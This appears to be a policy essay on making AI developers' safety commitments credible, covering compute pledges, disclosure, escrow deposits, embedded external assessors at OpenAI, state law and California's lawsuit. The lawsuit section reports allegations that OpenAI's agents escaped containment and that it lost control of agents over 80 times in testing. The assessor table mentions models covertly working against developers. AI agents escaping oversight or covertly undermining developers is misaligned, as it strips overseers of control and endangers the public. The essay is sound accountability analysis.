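A developer can state exactly how much compute it will provide and when, which OpenAI did not do in 2023. Suppose a developer promises two million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) every quarter for four years, for research on aligning models more capable than people. After a year it should have delivered eight million. If it has delivered 1.6 million, anyone who sees the records will agree that this is a fifth of what it promised for that year.

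The public usually cannot sue a company for breaking a promise it made in a blog post. Recruits are in a stronger position if their job offers repeat the promised amount of compute and entitle them to a payment when the company provides less. The company also can't hide a shortfall from them because they work there, although it can settle with them privately and ask for confidentiality.

A company could still meet such a pledge in letter only, by supplying its oldest chips or hours that product teams are allowed to interrupt. A fixed number of chip-hours also becomes less of a sacrifice as the company grows. Promising a share of each year's total chip-hours would prevent this, but it would commit the company to a bill it can't estimate.

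### Publishing headcount and compute

If developers regularly published figures for safety staff and compute, outsiders could notice a withdrawal without waiting for a leak. Few developers do, but independent indexes can put some pressure on the others. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, scores OpenAI's disclosures item by item. OpenAI scored 0 on explaining how it acquires training data, even though it had published a general description of its sources. An index could likewise give no credit for a general claim to be investing "aggressively" in alignment research.

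Rivals could learn something from a company's raw compute figures, but an auditor could check them privately and publish only the percentage of the promised compute that the company delivered. Relabelling is harder to prevent. A company whose alignment research is shrinking can keep its safety total steady by counting more of its product work as safety. It would have less room to do this if it published its definition of safety work and recalculated past years whenever the definition changed, as companies do when they change an accounting method.

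Securities law could make companies more accountable for their safety spending figures. A company that sells shares to the American public has to report its total spending on research and development, but no rule requires it to report how much went to safety. If it included a safety figure in its prospectus, investors could sue over a material falsehood. This would apply to OpenAI, which was preparing to go public in 2026.

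The protection is narrow, however. A company can truthfully report last year's safety spending and add that it may change the amount at any time. Investors can recover only what they lose on their shares, so they would have nothing to claim if the company cut safety research and the share price rose.

### Notice before a closure

American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but the federal rule applies only when at least 50 people lose their jobs at a single site. Superalignment and Mission Alignment each had fewer than 50 members, and OpenAI moved most of them to other teams, so both closures fell well below that threshold.

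A developer could adopt its own rule requiring it to announce, 60 days before closing a safety team, where the staff and compute will go. The closure would then be certain to be discovered, which would raise the exit cost in the model enough to deter a firm that plans to fund its team in full and withdraw early. Staff could also object while managers might still change their minds. A board committee could enforce the rule, or employees could if it were in their contracts.

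The rule would have to cover cuts to a team as well as its closure, because a company can remove most of a team's staff before closing it, as Microsoft did. It could take effect whenever a team loses a third of its staff or compute within six months. It would still miss a team that never received the resources the company promised, because that team's staff and compute would not have dropped.

### Money held outside the company

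Grants to universities are hard to take back, and OpenAI's grants remained in place after it disbanded the Superalignment team. Outside researchers still depend on the company because many experiments need access to its models, and it can decline to make new grants the following year.

A deposit would also secure a company's promise to fund its own research. In the earlier model, an opportunistic firm gained 25 by funding its team fully for three quarters and then withdrawing, 73 by delivering a fifth of what it promised and then withdrawing, and 36 by running a token team for four years. Suppose the firm must first give 75 to a trustee, who returns it after four years if the firm has kept its promise and otherwise donates it to university researchers. Forfeiting the deposit turns the three gains into losses of 50, 2 and 39. A committed firm that keeps its promise loses only the interest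 on 75.

The trustee would enforce the deposit under a contract but would need to see the firm's compute records, and the firm could still dispute what counts as delivery. The deposit also has to grow with the value of the firm's reputation. If that reputation were worth 150 to the opportunistic firm instead of 100, the deposit would have to exceed 123. No frontier developer seems to have posted such a deposit.

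### Assessors inside OpenAI

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of its models before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Outside testers evaluated GPT-5 for deception, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory work, among other things.

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit studied what had happened inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people.

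In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI set out the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before they published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

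OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they may speak to |
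| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no results on internal-only models in the public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

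Transluce published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The nonprofit says it is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves its staff. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. The unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027.

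Of these terms, the assessors' right to describe restrictions does the most to make it harder for OpenAI to withdraw. OpenAI can still limit what the assessors see, but they can tell the public that it did. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the equivalent right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

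Apollo complained publicly within three weeks. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A member of OpenAI's technical staff known as Roon replied that this part was the full training run of its next frontier model, according to the Arabic-language site Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). Outsiders can't yet tell which description is more accurate, but they learned of this dispute much sooner than of the Superalignment team's shortage.

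### How far the terms fall short

Altman's phrase "employee-like access" is vague, since employees of a large company don't all see the same things. But most can read internal messages and talk to colleagues without permission. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

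Apollo may not publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule matters because most of the evidence about OpenAI's compute pledge came from employees who spoke without permission. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee with bad news still has to weigh the risk of being identified, and OpenAI recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers.

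Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR said in October that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed then.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. These are reasonable points about a pilot, and Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners. But Altman didn't call his promise a long-term goal when he made it, and a lack of standards doesn't explain why assessors can't read Slack.

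OpenAI can also end the arrangement by letting the contracts expire after six weeks, about half a quarter. The safety team in the earlier model was meant to last 16 quarters. Goodfire's independence is a separate question. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. thezvi also says Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

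These assessments would probably not have uncovered the Superalignment shortage. The four organisations are studying how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them, and Mowshowitz notes that none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. An assessor with access to the compute records could check every quarter whether a company was meeting a pledge of chip-hours. If assessors raised the chance of discovering a withdrawal from one in four to three in four, the exit cost in the model would rise from 15 to 45, enough to deter early exit from a fully funded team.

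### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but it does not set required levels of safety staffing or spending. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages these risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

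A developer could make its safety team harder to close by writing the team and its budget into the framework it publishes under SB 53. Closing the team would then arguably be a material change that the developer had to explain, though only afterwards. But each company writes its own framework, so it can leave the team out, which is the easiest way to avoid this obligation.

Similarly, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but sets no minimum for staff, compute or spending.

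OpenAI also made a more specific legal commitment in October 2025, when it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure. The agreement kept its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control and gave the Foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, says that Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met the requirement about six weeks early. It also complains that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board.

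On this point, OpenAI did what the memorandum required and no more. That is better than its record on the compute pledge, perhaps because the memorandum specified a number, a deadline and an official who could object. Adding a director is also a much smaller commitment than giving up a fifth of a company's chips.

### California's lawsuit

On the same Monday that OpenAI named its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and its foundation in San Francisco. He accuses them of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community.

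California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

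OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told reporters that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

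The complaint's opening allegations cover monitoring, safeguards and test environments, but not the teams OpenAI closed or its compute pledge. The suit's general claim that OpenAI prioritises growth over safety resembles Leike's criticism, but Bonta has to show that OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were misleading, not that any reorganisation was wrong.

If he succeeds, other developers will have more to lose by advertising safety measures they don't maintain. But their lawyers might advise them to make fewer such claims or to use vaguer language. A promise of "robust" safety work is harder to prove false than a promise of two million chip-hours, so fear of lawsuits could make safety pledges less informative unless the law also requires companies to publish specific figures.

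### Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers

In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This is the reverse of what Meta did with its Responsible AI team, and about as easy to undo. The engineers kept their product skills, so managers could return them to product work a few at a time, and outsiders might never notice.

Anthropic would probably have paid the engineers anyway, so by transferring them it mainly gives up their product work, about 75 engineer-years every six months. Like other ongoing spending, the transfer becomes better evidence of commitment the longer it lasts, if Anthropic shows that the engineers are still in their new roles.

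The type of work also matters. Customers pay for a service that stays online and protects their data, so an opportunistic firm would fund much of the reliability and privacy work. Security is less clear-cut, because preventing the theft of a model protects the public as well as Anthropic's business. The transfer might be a very good decision and still reveal little about how Anthropic would treat research that has no commercial return.

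Anthropic's decision to delay its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, is probably a stronger signal because it has a specific date and postpones something the company sells. EconoTimes reports that the run will not start before January 2027. Outsiders can't see when the run starts, but employees can, and a new model released too soon after that date would raise questions.

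### The case for keeping the option to withdraw

All of these devices make it harder for a company to change its mind, which it sometimes should do. A company can't know in advance which safety research will succeed. If it has to commit to a team for four years even if the work fails, it may waste money that a better team could have used, or decide not to start a team at all.

Suppose a committed firm can fund one of two approaches, A or B, at a cost of 10 a year for four years. There is a 40 percent chance that A works, a 40 percent chance that B works and a 20 percent chance that neither does. An approach that works produces research worth 20 to the firm in each year it receives funding. The firm starts with A and learns after one year which approach works, if either does. It could make three kinds of commitment:

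| Commitment | If A works | If B works | If neither works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep team A for four years | 40 | −40 | −40 | −8 |
| Spend 10 a year on safety, through any team | 40 | 20 | −40 | 16 |
| None | 40 | 20 | −10 | 22 |

If the firm must keep team A, it expects to lose 8 and would rather not start the project. If it has promised to keep spending but can close the team and move the money, the project is worth 16. Complete freedom adds only 6, because it helps only when neither approach works, in which case the firm can stop paying after the first year.

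If announcing a programme also earns any firm a reputation worth 30 within the first year, an opportunistic firm that values neither approach would gain 20 by announcing a team without any commitment and leaving after a year. If it had to spend 10 a year for four years, it would lose 10, so it would not make that promise. A committed firm would still expect to gain 46. Promising total spending therefore separates the two kinds of firm and costs the committed one only 6, whereas promising to keep team A would cost it 30.

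The advantage of a total safety budget depends on how strictly the company defines what counts toward it. A budget that any team can use is harder to track than a named team, and the company can count work it would have done anyway, as Altman's restatement of the compute pledge allowed.

A company can avoid most of this by promising a total amount of compute for a particular problem and letting any team work on it. It could then close a failing team, provided it published where the compute went next. OpenAI's original pledge had roughly this form, but it needed a schedule, a clear denominator and an outsider with the right to check.
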